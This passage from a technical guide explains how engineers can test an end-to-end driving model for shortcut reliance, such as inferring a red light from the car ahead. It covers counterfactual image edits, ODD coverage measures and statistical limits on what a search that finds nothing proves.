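Causal confusion means that a model trained by imitation has learned the first relationship, with its probability of 1, instead of the second, which is correct. The dashboard brake light that de Haan and colleagues described in 2019 is an early example. More data of the same kind may not help, because the formula depends on what drivers do when the light is red and the car ahead goes, and recordings in which everyone obeys the light contain no such case.

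*CausalVAD* (2026) builds a correction of this type into the training of an end-to-end planner. Because this method requires retraining, it can't show what an existing model relies on. The engineers can test that by giving the existing model a frame in which a car is driving through a red light.

### The test in six steps

1. Name the cue, and decide in advance which result would count as reliance on it.
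2. Change only that cue, in frames from inside and outside the group.
3. Measure how the planned trajectory changes.
4. Make a control edit of the same size that should leave the plan alone.
5. Repeat the test on independent drives.
6. Let the model drive in closed-loop simulation, where its actions affect what happens next, and see whether the difference makes it less safe.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. The cue is whether the car ahead drives on or stops at the line. The engineers draw 60 of the 300 reserved drives and take two frames from each, one that belongs to the group and one that doesn't. Every frame shows a traffic light and a car ahead. They make four versions of each frame and also edit the preceding images, so that the car's movement is consistent. The table gives the average speed the model plans for two seconds ahead, in metres per second:

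| Edited scene | Frames in the group | Frames outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Green light, car ahead drives on | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Green light, car ahead stops | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Red light, car ahead drives on | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| Red light, car ahead stops | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Effect of the car** (light stays red) | **5.8** | **0.7** |
| **Effect of the light** (car drives on) | **1.5** | **6.9** |

In the group, the plan follows the car ahead and hardly responds to the light, whereas outside the group it mostly follows the light, as it should. The engineers have to measure the car's effect at red, because stopping behind a stopped car is correct at green. At green, the same change to the car shifts the planned speed by more than 7 metres per second in both columns, as it would in a flawless model.

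Averages can hide differences between frames, so the engineers also count the frames in which the model relies on the shortcut. These are frames where, with the light red, the plan crosses the line if the car ahead drives on but not if it stops. They make up 46 of the 60 frames tested from the group and 5 of the 60 tested from outside it. If the group contains 3,600 of the 21,600 junction frames in the reserved drives, the model relies on the shortcut in about 2,760 frames inside the group and 1,500 outside it. Counting only the group's frames as affected would include about 840 unaffected frames and miss about a third of the affected ones.

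As a control, the engineers erase the car ahead with the same software and paste it back in the same place. This disturbs the same pixels without changing the scene. If the planned speed shifts by only 0.3 metres per second, traces of the editing can't explain an effect of 5.8 metres per second. But a shift of 4 would make the test useless, because those traces could account for most of the effect.

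They can also compare the edited frames with the roughly 108 real frames from the reserved drives in which the car ahead and the light give conflicting cues. If the model crosses on red about as often in these real frames as in matching edited ones, the edits are probably realistic enough.

With one frame per drive, the 60 results are nearly independent, and the share of 46 in 60 has a 95% interval of about 65% to 86%. Sixty frames from five encounters would give little more information than five independent results. Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. With 40 harmless groups and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the engineers should expect two, so they should repeat any positive result on drives they haven't used yet.

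A test of a repair must not depend on the rule that guided the repair. In an experiment with a simulated planner, Guo and colleagues hid every object that counted as physically irrelevant under their rule. A stability test that then deleted the same objects gave the maximum score of 1.00, because there was nothing left to delete. With their own, more selective repair, a planner that relied heavily on shortcuts scored 0.99 on this test but 0.92 when they inserted a new irrelevant object instead.

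The last step is to let the model drive in simulation. Suppose the engineers simulate 200 approaches in which the car ahead crosses just after the light turns red, and the model follows it across in 31 of them. In most of the other 169, the model first plans to follow but brakes once that car has moved away. Without a car ahead, it crosses on red once in 200 approaches. The shortcut is therefore dangerous, but it leads the model to cross on red much less often than the single-frame test suggests. A single-frame test can also understate a danger, because small errors in each plan can add up until the vehicle leaves its lane.

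### Ways to change the cue

The quickest way to remove the car ahead from an image is to cover it with a grey box. Kim and Canny (2017) used masking to test the regions that a driving model attended to. But grey boxes don't appear in real road scenes, so the plan may change because of the box rather than because the car is missing. An unchanged plan is also ambiguous, because the box still marks where the car was. Bojarski and co-authors (2017) instead shifted the salient objects within the image, which keeps them visible but can leave a seam or gap where they used to be.

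Image-editing software can fill the gap with plausible background. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, removed pedestrians this way and checked the results with an independent detector. It found the pedestrian in all of the original images and still found one in 8.5% of the edited ones. Filling similar patches on empty road moved the plans by 5% to 17% as much as removing the pedestrian did, which gives a rough idea of the effect of the editing itself. They edited only the front camera's image, so they used only frames in which no other camera showed the pedestrian. Otherwise the pedestrian would have been missing from one view but present in another.

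Keeping all the other inputs fixed can also create impossible scenes. Gagvani and colleagues edited the camera image but left the route command and the car's past motion unchanged. If an edit turns a red light green, the recorded motion may still be that of a car braking for red. They found internal units that responded to changes in traffic lights and stop signs. In a separate test, turning individual units up or down changed the planned path or braking. These results suggest that a traffic light can affect the plan through internal units, but other units could cancel the effect, so the engineers should measure the plan directly after each image edit.

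To produce a generated counterfactual, a generative model alters the image until the driving model's decision flips, and the analyst looks at what changed. The analyst doesn't have to name a cue in advance, so this method can reveal one that nobody suspected, but the generator often changes several things at once. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) lists visual artefacts, missing objects and biases from the generator's training among the known problems.

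Some generators are unsuitable for finding shortcuts because of what they are designed to preserve. The method in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) penalises changes to features that correlate with the label without causing it. This is meant to make the explanations more useful, and may well do so. But a shortcut is one of these features, so the generator would tend to leave it alone even if the model depended on it.

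A simulator gives full control over the car and the light and keeps all cameras consistent over time. It is also the practical way to test dangerous behaviour in closed loop. But its images differ from real ones, and a model trained on real roads may behave differently in simulation. The engineers should first rebuild some of the 60 real scenes in the simulator and check that the effects in the table reappear.

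Removing internal units is fast and needs no image editing, but it can put the network into a state that no camera image would produce. Guo and colleagues set a detected object's internal description to zero, which differs from showing the planner an empty road. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed three units from GTRS, the driving score rose, but the increase didn't identify a shortcut. A network may also use a "car ahead" unit both to keep its distance and as a substitute for the light. Removing the unit takes away both uses, so removal can't replace the comparison in the table.

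### What newer driving models respond to

Yang, Huang and colleagues tested six published driving models, three of which also process language. They compared each model's original plan with its plans after two edits, using 246 real scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. One edit removed the pedestrian, and the other darkened and tinted the image to look like night. For every model, the night edit moved the plan further on average than removing the pedestrian did.

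This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. The car was stationary in most scenes, so it often didn't need to react to the pedestrian. The night edit also isn't a control of equal size, because it changed the whole image while the removal changed only a small part.

They therefore repeated the test with the input speed set to 4 and 8 metres per second, and counted only the 787 cases across the six models where the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of the pedestrian. Including the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and increased the clearance by at least half a metre in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). Images from a stationary car combined with a speed of 8 metres per second are unusual input, but the result was just as poor at the recorded speeds, with one avoidance in 53 cases.

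Even when a plan moved, it often moved the wrong way. Of the 121 plans that moved by at least half a metre at the recorded speeds, 43 increased clearance and 42 decreased it. SimLingo was trained in a simulator, and its plans moved towards the pedestrian in 32 scenes and away in 13. The researchers attribute part of this to the switch from simulated to real images. All of these tests were open-loop, meaning the plans never controlled a car, so the models might have reacted later.

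These results show models mostly failing to use a valid reason, while the city model's group concerns its use of an invalid one. A good test should cover both problems, because a model that responds to neither the car ahead nor the light would pass a test for the shortcut alone. The table therefore includes the effect of the light.

The size of an effect doesn't show whether the cue is valid. Guo and colleagues built 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner programmed to brake for mailboxes. On average, a mailbox influenced the plan slightly more than a vehicle in the planner's path did. When they flagged every object with a large influence, only 34% of the flagged objects were shortcuts. When they also required that the object could not physically affect the car, the figure rose to 95%, and they still found 89% of the shortcuts. A rule like this would fail for the car ahead, because it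 can physically affect the car being driven. The engineers have to judge validity from the scene, as they did when they compared the car's two actions at red lights.

Common open-loop scores are a poor substitute for such tests. When Guo and colleagues hid the objects that SparseDrive relied on without physical reason, its average distance from the recorded path rose only from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it is unclear whether better driving scores in models that process language come from causal reasoning or from shortcuts in the language, because the standard scores can't separate the two.

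### From many counterfactuals to one tested rule

The engineers could name the car ahead as a possible cue because one of them already suspected it. In *GIFT*, Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024) developed a method that both proposes and tests cues. One of their experiments used a classifier that decides from a front-camera image whether the car can turn right. For an earlier study, a team that included Zablocki had deliberately trained this classifier to answer "no" when vehicles were on the left, which shouldn't matter for a right turn.

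GIFT first generates a counterfactual for each of about 150 images. A vision-language model describes how each image differs from its counterfactual. A language model then reads all the descriptions and proposes general rules, such as "dense traffic in the left lane leads to 'cannot turn right'". Finally, GIFT tests the most promising rules by adding the feature to images that lack it and removing it from images that have it.

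The result of this test is the causal concept effect. Let *M*(*x*) be 1 if the classifier answers "cannot turn right" for image *x* and 0 otherwise, and let *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ be copies of the image with the feature added or removed. For *N* images,

$$\text{effect}=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{feature absent}}\big[M(x^{+})-M(x)\big]+\sum_{\text{feature present}}\big[M(x)-M(x^{-})\big]\right)$$

The effect was 51% for dense traffic in general, 45% for dense traffic in the left lane and 27% for dense traffic close to the car. The left-lane figure is the difference between the 47% of images in which the edits changed the answer in the expected direction and the 2% in which they changed it in the opposite direction. The general rule may score highest partly because dense traffic usually fills the left lane too. Separating the general effect from the left-lane effect would require adding traffic to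 the other lanes while keeping the left lane empty.

The test also showed that one correlation was misleading. In the first version of the paper, Zablocki and colleagues reported a higher correlation score for traffic close to the car (14.0) than for traffic in the left lane (10.3), although the close traffic had a smaller causal effect.

*Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) reports a user study with two groups of 20 people. Nobody found the planted shortcut from ordinary images and the classifier's answers, but 65% found it when they also saw counterfactuals. A language model prompted to guess likely biases without any counterfactuals failed to identify the shortcut. GIFT also failed when it described each image separately rather than the differences within a pair.

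The measured effects can be far too low. In another experiment, Zablocki and colleagues used 12 classifiers trained on simple rules, such as "the image contains a metal object". GIFT ranked the true rule first for 11 of them. These classifiers were at least 96% accurate, so adding or removing the right object should have changed nearly every answer. But the measured effect of the true rules was only 24% to 72%, probably because many edits didn't work properly. A weak effect in edited driving scenes is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores a cue.

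To use GIFT on the city model, the engineers could treat "the plan crosses the stop line" as a yes-or-no answer. However, the driving experiment tested GIFT on one planted shortcut in a classifier, not on a planner. GIFT also can't find a cue that its image generator can't change. Some generators can't move objects, for example, so GIFT would miss a shortcut based on an object's position if it used one of them. GIFT needed at least 20 image pairs to find the shortcut reliably in that experiment, so it could easily miss a shortcut that works only in low sun if few of the images show low sun.

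### Conditions outside the test

The engineers have confirmed that the city model sometimes takes the light's state from the car ahead. This proves the existence claim for the whole ODD and refutes the absence claim. However, the effect of 5.8 metres per second applies only to driving like that in the 60 drives. If none of those drives took place in snow, the effect in snow could be zero, or larger because snow covers the signal.

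An effect can depend entirely on conditions. Besides braking for mailboxes, Guo and colleagues' artificial planner braked for billboards, but only in sunny scenes. No number of tests in rain or at night would have revealed the billboard effect, and testing only in sunshine would have made the problem look more common than it was.

Yang, Huang and colleagues tested how well results from real images carry over from Boston, where traffic drives on the right, to Singapore, where it drives on the left. The models ranked in the same order in both cities by how far they planned to drive and by how much they reacted to pedestrians who required no reaction. The measured values did not carry over, nor did the conclusion about whether seeing a pedestrian made the plan safer.

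The engineers could edit snow into the 60 frames, but the result would depend on how well the software imitates snow on roads, signals and camera lenses. They would also have to think of snow, and of every other condition missing from their drives.

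## Showing that the frames cover the operational design domain

The engineers need a list of the conditions that the ODD allows to find out which ones are missing from their 400 drives. With it, they can discover, for example, that nobody has explained a frame from a snowy roundabout at night. The list is less useful for finding where the model changes its strategy, because the model may respond to a cue that no list of road conditions includes.

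### Writing the ODD as attributes and values

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually cited as ISO 34503, specifies how to describe an ODD. It arranges operating conditions in a hierarchy with scenery, environment and moving elements at the top. Scenery includes zones, junctions, the drivable area and temporary structures. The standard describes the drivable area by its type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface. The environment includes wind, rainfall, snowfall, airborne particles and light. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), a British guide to applying the standard, developed from a taxonomy that BSI published in 2020 and withdrew in March 2025.

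An ODD specification then contains statements about these attributes. In Shakeri's notation, each statement has an attribute, a comparison sign and a value, as in "road type = motorway", "pedestrians present = false" or "speed < 60 km/h". Shakeri objects to the name "ODD taxonomy" because the hierarchy covers everything a vehicle could meet on the road, and only the statements specify the part that one system was designed for.

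Numeric attributes must be divided into ranges before anyone can count them. For a parking system, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, classify rain as light below 2.5 millimetres an hour and heavy from 7.7. They divide fog into five classes by visibility, from above 1,610 metres to below 60 metres.

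The engineers can tag most frames automatically. A map gives the road type and the junction, the time and position give the height and direction of the sun, and a weather service or a classifier gives the weather. Small error rates affect rare tags most. The 400 drives contain 648,000 dry frames and 3,600 snowy ones. If a classifier labels 1% of the dry frames as snow, it adds 6,480 false snow frames, and almost two thirds of the frames tagged as snow show a dry road. Rare tags are therefore worth checking by hand.

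### Five ways to count coverage

Suppose the engineers describe the ODD with eight attributes and give each four values, such as dry, damp, wet and snowy for the road surface. That makes 32 values. There are 28 ways to choose two attributes, each with 4 × 4 combinations of values, which gives 448 pairs. The 56 ways to choose three attributes give 3,584 triples. A full combination, or cell, fixes all eight attributes, and there are 4⁸ = 65,536 of them.

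The share of the domain that 400 drives reach depends on how common each attribute value is. In the table, one value of each attribute applies in 85% of future drives and the other three in 5% each. The attributes are independent, and each drive stays in one cell.

| What counts as covered | Number possible | Most that 400 drives could reach | Expected from 400 random drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each value | 32 | 100% | 100% |
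| Each pair of values | 448 | 100% | 79% |
| Each triple of values | 3,584 | 100% | 42% |
| Each cell | 65,536 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Share of future driving that takes place in a cell already seen | – | 90% | 73% |

All five rows describe the same drives, so a manufacturer who reports "100% coverage" and one who reports 0.2% may have done identical work.

Test planners often aim to cover pairs of attribute values because every drive contains 28 of them. Any two attributes have 16 combinations of values, so covering all pairs takes at least 16 drives, and a well-planned set doesn't need many more. *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation* (2023) adds sampling of exact parameter values to this kind of combinatorial planning, to reach higher coverage and find more faults. But a set of drives can contain every pair and still miss a fault that needs three conditions at once. If the city model follows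 the car ahead only when all three of low sun, a wet road and a van ahead are present, the engineers could have covered every pair of these conditions without seeing the fault.

The last row weights each cell by its share of future driving:

$$\text{coverage}=\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{cells seen}}\Pr(s)$$

About 146 different cells, 0.2% of the total, account for 73% of the driving. This figure can support a claim about how much driving is covered, but it is a poor guide to danger because the missing 27% includes most of the cells with several unusual conditions at once.

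Christensen and colleagues separate the ranges of an ODD's parameters from the relations between them, such as the way a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn. These relations make some cells impossible, and including those cells in the denominator understates coverage. A drive can also pass through several cells. If each drive passed through ten, 400 drives could reach 6% of the cells, but with only about three minutes of driving in each cell reached.

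### Rare conditions that have to coincide

If two independent conditions are each present in 1% of drives, they coincide in one drive in 10,000. The engineers' 400 drives therefore have about a 4% chance of including even one such drive. For a 95% chance, they would need about 30,000 drives, or 15,000 hours. Real conditions are often not independent. Snow and darkness, for example, coincide more often than multiplying their separate frequencies would give, so it is better to estimate the pair's frequency from weather records.

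Rather than wait for a combination of conditions to turn up, it is more practical to send cars to where it is snowing or to simulate the combination. Whether a simulated frame counts depends on the condition. In *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) studied a fixed camera that watches the area behind a reversing truck. Low sun from one side could cause glare, and the simulator CARLA did not reproduce this reliably. They added the sun's position to their ODD template, which has about 300 configurable elements, and gave CARLA a lower fidelity rating when the sun was at most 10 degrees high and within 10 degrees of the critical direction. Their program then rejected CARLA for this test and accepted a physical scale model. The engineers could keep a similar list of cells in which they don't accept simulated frames, such as low sun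 at a traffic light.

### Coverage measured on real traffic

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, extracted over 200,000 scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They used ten categories, such as another car cutting in, and 18 tags for the surrounding vehicles, such as "truck" or "changing lane to the left". Their first measure asks whether each tag occurs at least *n* times in each category:

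$$\text{coverage}(n)=\frac{1}{180}\sum_{(L,\,C)}\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{N(L,C)}{n}\right)$$

The sum runs over the 18 × 10 = 180 combinations of a tag *L* and a category *C*, and *N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of scenarios in category *C* with tag *L*. A merge into an occupied lane while another vehicle changed lane to the left occurred 13 times, so this combination counts fully for *n* = 10 and as 13% for *n* = 100.

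All 180 combinations of tag and category occurred at least ten times, so coverage was 100% for *n* = 10. But only about 75% of the recorded time belonged to any scenario. In the rest, there was either no other vehicle or none that fitted any of the ten categories. Adding an eleventh category, "no vehicle ahead", would have raised this figure to 100% without any new recordings.

De Gelder and colleagues rightly conclude that broad categories can give full coverage while leaving out important information. None of their 18 tags describes the weather, so they would have found 100% coverage even if their data included no rain.

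*Operational design domain driven coverage* (2023) measures how well tests cover continuous quantities such as the speed of an approaching car. Each tested value represents an interval around it and adds to the coverage the probability that real traffic falls in that interval. *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (Weissensteiner and Stettinger, 2024) applies this approach to two scenarios at a real intersection, using distributions of speed, heading, sideways position and timing from recorded traffic. Choosing test values from these distributions instead of spacing them evenly cut the number of tests by 83% in one scenario and 76% in the other, for the same average precision. These percentages don't measure how much of an ODD the tests covered.

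Weissensteiner and Stettinger also note that anyone can reach full coverage by using very wide intervals. They therefore suggest requiring a second criterion alongside coverage, which limits how much the real values may vary around the tested one. They cite Mori and colleagues (2022), who found certain ways of dividing conditions into discrete scenarios inadequate for judging neural networks. That work concerned only perception, but a model that drives from camera images also relies on perception.

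Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how fast the data thin out. They tested an object detector on 10,000 road images from the BDD100K dataset and divided the results by weather and time of day:

| Condition | People in the images | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

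Even with only two attributes and thousands of images, one cell held just 22 people, and the cell for trucks on foggy nights held a single truck, which the detector missed. Fog contributes so little to the overall figure that the weak result there doesn't show. Herd and colleagues suggest collecting more data for such a cell or keeping the system out of those conditions. The engineers, who have two snowy drives, can likewise collect more or exclude snow from the ODD, in which case they need no evidence about it.

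### Estimating what nobody has seen

All of these measures start from a list. If the list comes from the data, as it does when a clustering algorithm defines the scenario types, the engineers also have to ask how many types the data does not yet include.

Hauer and colleagues approached this in 2019 through the coupon collector's problem. A collector receives one random coupon at a time and wants a complete set. If there are *N* equally common types and the collector already has *k*, the next coupon is new with probability (*N* − *k*)/*N*, so the average wait for a new one is *N*/(*N* − *k*) coupons. For ten types, the average waits add up to 10/10 + 10/9 + … + 10/1, or about 29 coupons, and the last type takes ten of them. When some types are rarer, the rarest account for most of the wait.

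To allow for an unknown type, Hauer's group added an imaginary one with a chosen frequency and reduced the other frequencies to compensate. They then ran many simulations, each drawing types at random until every type had appeared. The amount of data required is the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the simulations.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied this to highD. They trained a neural network to sort three-second scenes into categories and repeated the analysis with different numbers of categories. The first row of the table gives Hauer's result on artificial data for comparison.

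| Categories | Scenes needed if the unknown type makes up 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (artificial data) | 2,991 | 29,996 | 332,544 |
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

In the first column, dividing the same traffic more finely raises the requirement ninefold, probably because some of the finer categories contained only one of the 9,841 training scenes. A type that rare requires about 30,000 draws by itself, whatever the frequency of the imaginary type. In the last column, the imaginary type is by far the rarest, so the number of categories hardly matters.

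Roßberg and colleagues had 14,058 scenes, enough for only one of their nine settings. Their figures are approximate, because the full calculation would have required trillions of simulations and they ran 100,000. They had also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common. The category frequencies and the numbers of scenes needed therefore differ from those for a motorway.

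The argument also has a gap because it allows for only one unknown type. Suppose there are 20, each as frequent as the hypothetical one. Each has a 5% chance of being absent from the data, so the chance that at least one is absent is about 64%. A claim about all shortcuts together depends more on the total frequency of all unseen types than on whether any single type is absent.

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, addresses that total:

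$$\Pr(\text{the next drive is of an unseen type})\approx\frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of drives}}$$

Suppose that of ten drives, five were dry by day, two were wet by day, and there was one each of dry by night, wet by night and snow. Three types occurred once, so the estimated probability that the next drive will be of a new type is 3/10. This works because we can treat each drive in turn as the next one and compare it with the other nine. Its type is new only if it occurred once, which is true for three of the ten drives.

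In the earlier example with 65,536 cells, we would expect about 107 of the 146 cells seen to have occurred in only one drive each. The estimated share of driving outside the cells seen is therefore 107/400, or 27%, which matches the true share. The engineers could have calculated this estimate without knowing any of the true frequencies.

The engineers have to count drives for this estimate, not frames. Each drive supplies 1,800 frames of its cell, so if they counted frames, no cell would occur exactly once among the 720,000 and the estimate would be zero. This is an extreme case of the problem that effective sample size describes. The estimate also applies only to future drives like the recorded ones. The engineers can't tell from it whether the unseen 27% consists of harmless variations or includes the conditions in which the model runs red lights.

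### One condition, several strategies

If the engineers could record a drive in every one of the 65,536 cells, they would cover all the conditions in the taxonomy, but they might still miss some of the model's behavior. The cells group frames by those conditions, and the model may respond to different things.

Guo and colleagues' artificial planner braked for mailboxes. A typical ODD description has no attribute for mailboxes, so a cell such as "dry, daytime, residential street" would include frames with and without them. An examiner could explain ten frames from that cell, mark it as covered, and miss the shortcut. The gap is subtler for the planner that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested. The taxonomy includes construction sites as temporary structures, but the planner's error was discovered when the cones stood in the opposite lane, and few people would think to make that an attribute.

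Poh and colleagues found that a planner did better where a training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction, so a relevant condition may not be a property of the road. Two identical streets in identical weather belong to the same cell, yet the model may have memorized one in training and have to generalize to the other. The engineers can add "seen in training" as an attribute, but they wouldn't find it in a standard for describing roads.

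Herd and colleagues assume that the detector fails with roughly constant probability within a cell. This makes the statistics manageable and is reasonable for a detector whose main difficulty is fog, but it doesn't hold for a model that relies on a shortcut. Where the city model relies on the car ahead, it is nearly always right when that car obeys the light and nearly always wrong when the car doesn't. The cell's average failure rate describes neither situation, and it would change if local drivers became more careless.

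The mismatch can also reduce the number of frames the engineers need. If the model processes traffic lights the same way on asphalt and concrete, they don't need separate frames for each surface, and a few well-chosen attributes might be enough for this part of the claim. But they would need to show from the explanations and interventions, not from the ODD description, that the surface makes no difference.

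### Setting the groups against the conditions

The obvious way to get it is a table with conditions as rows and groups of explanations as columns. Suppose the engineers assign each of the 1,800 encounters with a traffic light and a car ahead in the 300 reserved drives to the group that fits most of its frames. The numbers are invented:

| Condition | Drives | Relevance mostly on the light | Mostly on the car ahead | No known group | Share on the car ahead |
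|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, no low sun | 216 | 1,180 | 104 | 12 | 8% |
| Dry, low sun | 54 | 162 | 158 | 4 | 49% |
| Wet | 29 | 136 | 36 | 2 | 21% |
| Snow or ice | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 33% |

Low sun clearly matters, but it doesn't determine which strategy the model uses, because the encounters in that row split almost evenly. Something else about those encounters must make the difference. The engineers might guess that it is the sun's direction and divide the row again. If the relevance is mostly on the car ahead in 150 of the 160 encounters in which the car drove towards the sun, and in only 8 of the other 164, they have found an attribute that their list lacked. Skoglund and colleagues added the sun's position to their template because they already knew about glare, whereas here the explanations would have led the engineers to it.

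The 104 encounters in the first row are more troubling because nothing on the list distinguishes them from the 1,180 in which the model used the light. The cue could be a van that hides the signal or a junction that was in the model's training data, and the engineers would have to look at the frames to guess.

With hundreds of rows, they can rank them by how mixed they are. Roßberg and colleagues use Shannon entropy to check whether scenes in the same category lead to the same manoeuvre, and the measure works here too:

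$$H=-\sum_g p_g\log_2 p_g$$

where *p*ᵍ is the share of the row's encounters in group *g*. It is 0 if all encounters belong to one group and 1.58 if three groups are equally common. The first row scores 0.48 and the low-sun row 1.08, so the engineers would inspect low sun first. They should calculate this on drives that played no part in forming the groups. With 64 categories, Roßberg and colleagues' average entropy was 0.04 on the training scenes and 0.56 on new ones, so categories that had looked almost pure turned out to be mixed.

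A row without mixing is weaker evidence than it looks. If all six snow encounters had fallen in the first group, they would still have come from one drive, so a strategy that the model uses on other snowy days could easily be missing from them. The table also can't have many rows, because crossing 12 groups with all 65,536 cells gives 786,432 entries, nearly all of them empty. The engineers therefore have to pick two or three attributes at a time, and they may pick the wrong ones.

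The columns count where the relevance fell, which isn't always what the model relied on. The edited scenes showed that the suspicious group includes some frames in which the model doesn't rely on the car ahead and misses others in which it does. The rates of these errors could differ between rows. In low sun, the model might rely on the car ahead in almost all of the group's frames, while on an ordinary dry day it might just be keeping its distance in most of them. Repeating the intervention within each important row would show how much the rates differ.

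### When new groups stop appearing

Engineers who cluster explanations as drives come in will usually see many new groups at first and fewer later. Suppose they found 11 groups in the first 50 of the 100 tuning drives, a twelfth by drive 70, and no new ones in the last 30. That would not be enough to conclude that the model has only 12 strategies.

The curve may have flattened simply because of how the clustering works. Roßberg and colleagues fixed the number of categories in advance, and their network assigns every scene to the nearest one, so even a scene unlike any earlier one gets an existing label. Spectral clustering links an isolated map to its nearest neighbours, which tends to absorb it into an existing group. In Delzer and Bender's tests, SpRAy often failed to separate a group that made up 2% of a class. A strategy that appears in one drive in a hundred may therefore be in the data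 without ever forming its own group.

This also undermines the Good–Turing estimate for strategies, which depends on the number of types seen exactly once. DBSCAN, for example, treats a lone point as noise, so no group ever has a single member and the estimate is always zero. The engineers can fix this by keeping the outliers. If they draw one encounter from each of the 300 reserved drives and three of these resemble neither a known group nor each other, the estimate is 3/300, or 1%. Someone has to look at the three, because some may be poor attribution maps rather than real strategies.

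Even a perfect clustering algorithm can only group what the drives contain. A strategy that the model uses in 1% of drives has a 37% chance of being absent from all 100 tuning drives. If the drives follow the same 20 routes, later drives mostly repeat earlier ones, and the curve flattens sooner than it would on new streets. The curve's shape also depends on the order of the drives. If the only snowy drives came early, the curve would rise early and then stay flat, so the engineers should shuffle the drives many times and average the curves.

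A flat curve is better evidence if the engineers first check that it would have risen if there were another strategy to find. They can take the model copies with planted cues, choose cues that are active in a known share of drives, and count how many drives it takes for each cue to form its own group. If a cue present in 5% of drives reliably forms its own group within 60 drives, a flat stretch of 60 drives is evidence against other strategies that are as common and as easy to separate.

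The engineers can also apply Dreyer and colleagues' prototypes to frames from another city or season. If the threshold that flags 1% of the tuning frames also flags about 1% of the new frames, the known groups probably describe the model there too, at least as far as the concepts capture what the model relies on. If it flags 4%, the flat curve held only for the old routes, and the engineers have to cluster the new frames and start counting again.

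## Working out what an empty search proves and wording the claim

Suppose the engineers retrain the city model until it stops inferring the traffic light's state from the car ahead. They tune their analysis on old drives the retraining didn't use, then record 400 new drives, chosen at random from the driving the service will do. They explain one frame from each second of driving, group the explanations, and test every suspicious group with edited scenes. None of the tests confirms a shortcut.

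The new model may have no shortcuts. It may also have one that is too rare to appear in 400 drives, or one that the engineers' methods can't detect even though it appears in many frames. More driving reduces only the risk of missing a rare shortcut, so the engineers have to calculate the two limits separately.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the share of driving in which the model relies on a shortcut, and suppose the engineers check *n* independent observations. Each one is free of the shortcut with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest prevalence that would still leave a 5% chance of finding nothing satisfies

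$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.00\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the resulting limit of 3/*n*, the "rule of three", to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications so far. The rule works well for more than about 30 observations. For 100 observations it gives 3%, and the exact limit is 2.95%. Here "95% confidence" means that if the prevalence were higher than 3/*n*, at least 95 in 100 such searches would have found a case.

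Using all 720,000 frames as *n* gives a limit of 0.0004%, but the frames are not independent. At a correlation of 0.2 within drives, they are equivalent to only 1,996 independent frames, which raises the limit to 0.15%.

Counting drives gives the same result. If none of the 400 drives contains the shortcut, at most 3/400, or 0.75%, of future drives contain it. For a rare shortcut, the correlation within drives is roughly the share of frames it affects in a drive where it occurs. A correlation of 0.2 therefore means it affects about a fifth of the frames in such a drive, and a fifth of 0.75% is 0.15% of all frames.

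The engineers can't estimate this correlation from a search that found no cases. They can use a value from the old model's shortcut, or assume the worst case, a shortcut that lasts for the whole drive, like one caused by a smear on the lens. Under the worst-case assumption, the limit is 0.75%.

Even 0.15% could cause many problems, since it amounts to 5.4 seconds in every hour of driving. If the undiscovered shortcut resembled the old one, with encounters lasting 12 seconds and a misleading cue in one of every 200, the model would encounter a misleading cue about once in 440 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would encounter more than 20 misleading cues a day.

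The limit for a single condition is much weaker. If 12 of the 400 drives took place on rainy nights, they are worth about 60 independent observations, and the limit for rainy nights is 5%. Rainy nights make up 3% of the drives, so a model that used a shortcut 5% of the time on rainy nights and never elsewhere would use it 0.15% of the time across all drives, which equals the overall limit.

### Cases the search overlooks

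The rule assumes that the engineers recognise every case in their sample. If they recognise only a share *s*, each observation reveals a case with probability *sp* instead of *p*, and the limit becomes 3/(*sn*). With *s* = 60%, the limit rises from 0.15% to 0.25% overall and from 5% to about 8% on rainy nights. Veterinarians make the same kind of correction when they test herds for disease. All the disease-detection formulas in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* allow for tests that miss infected animals.

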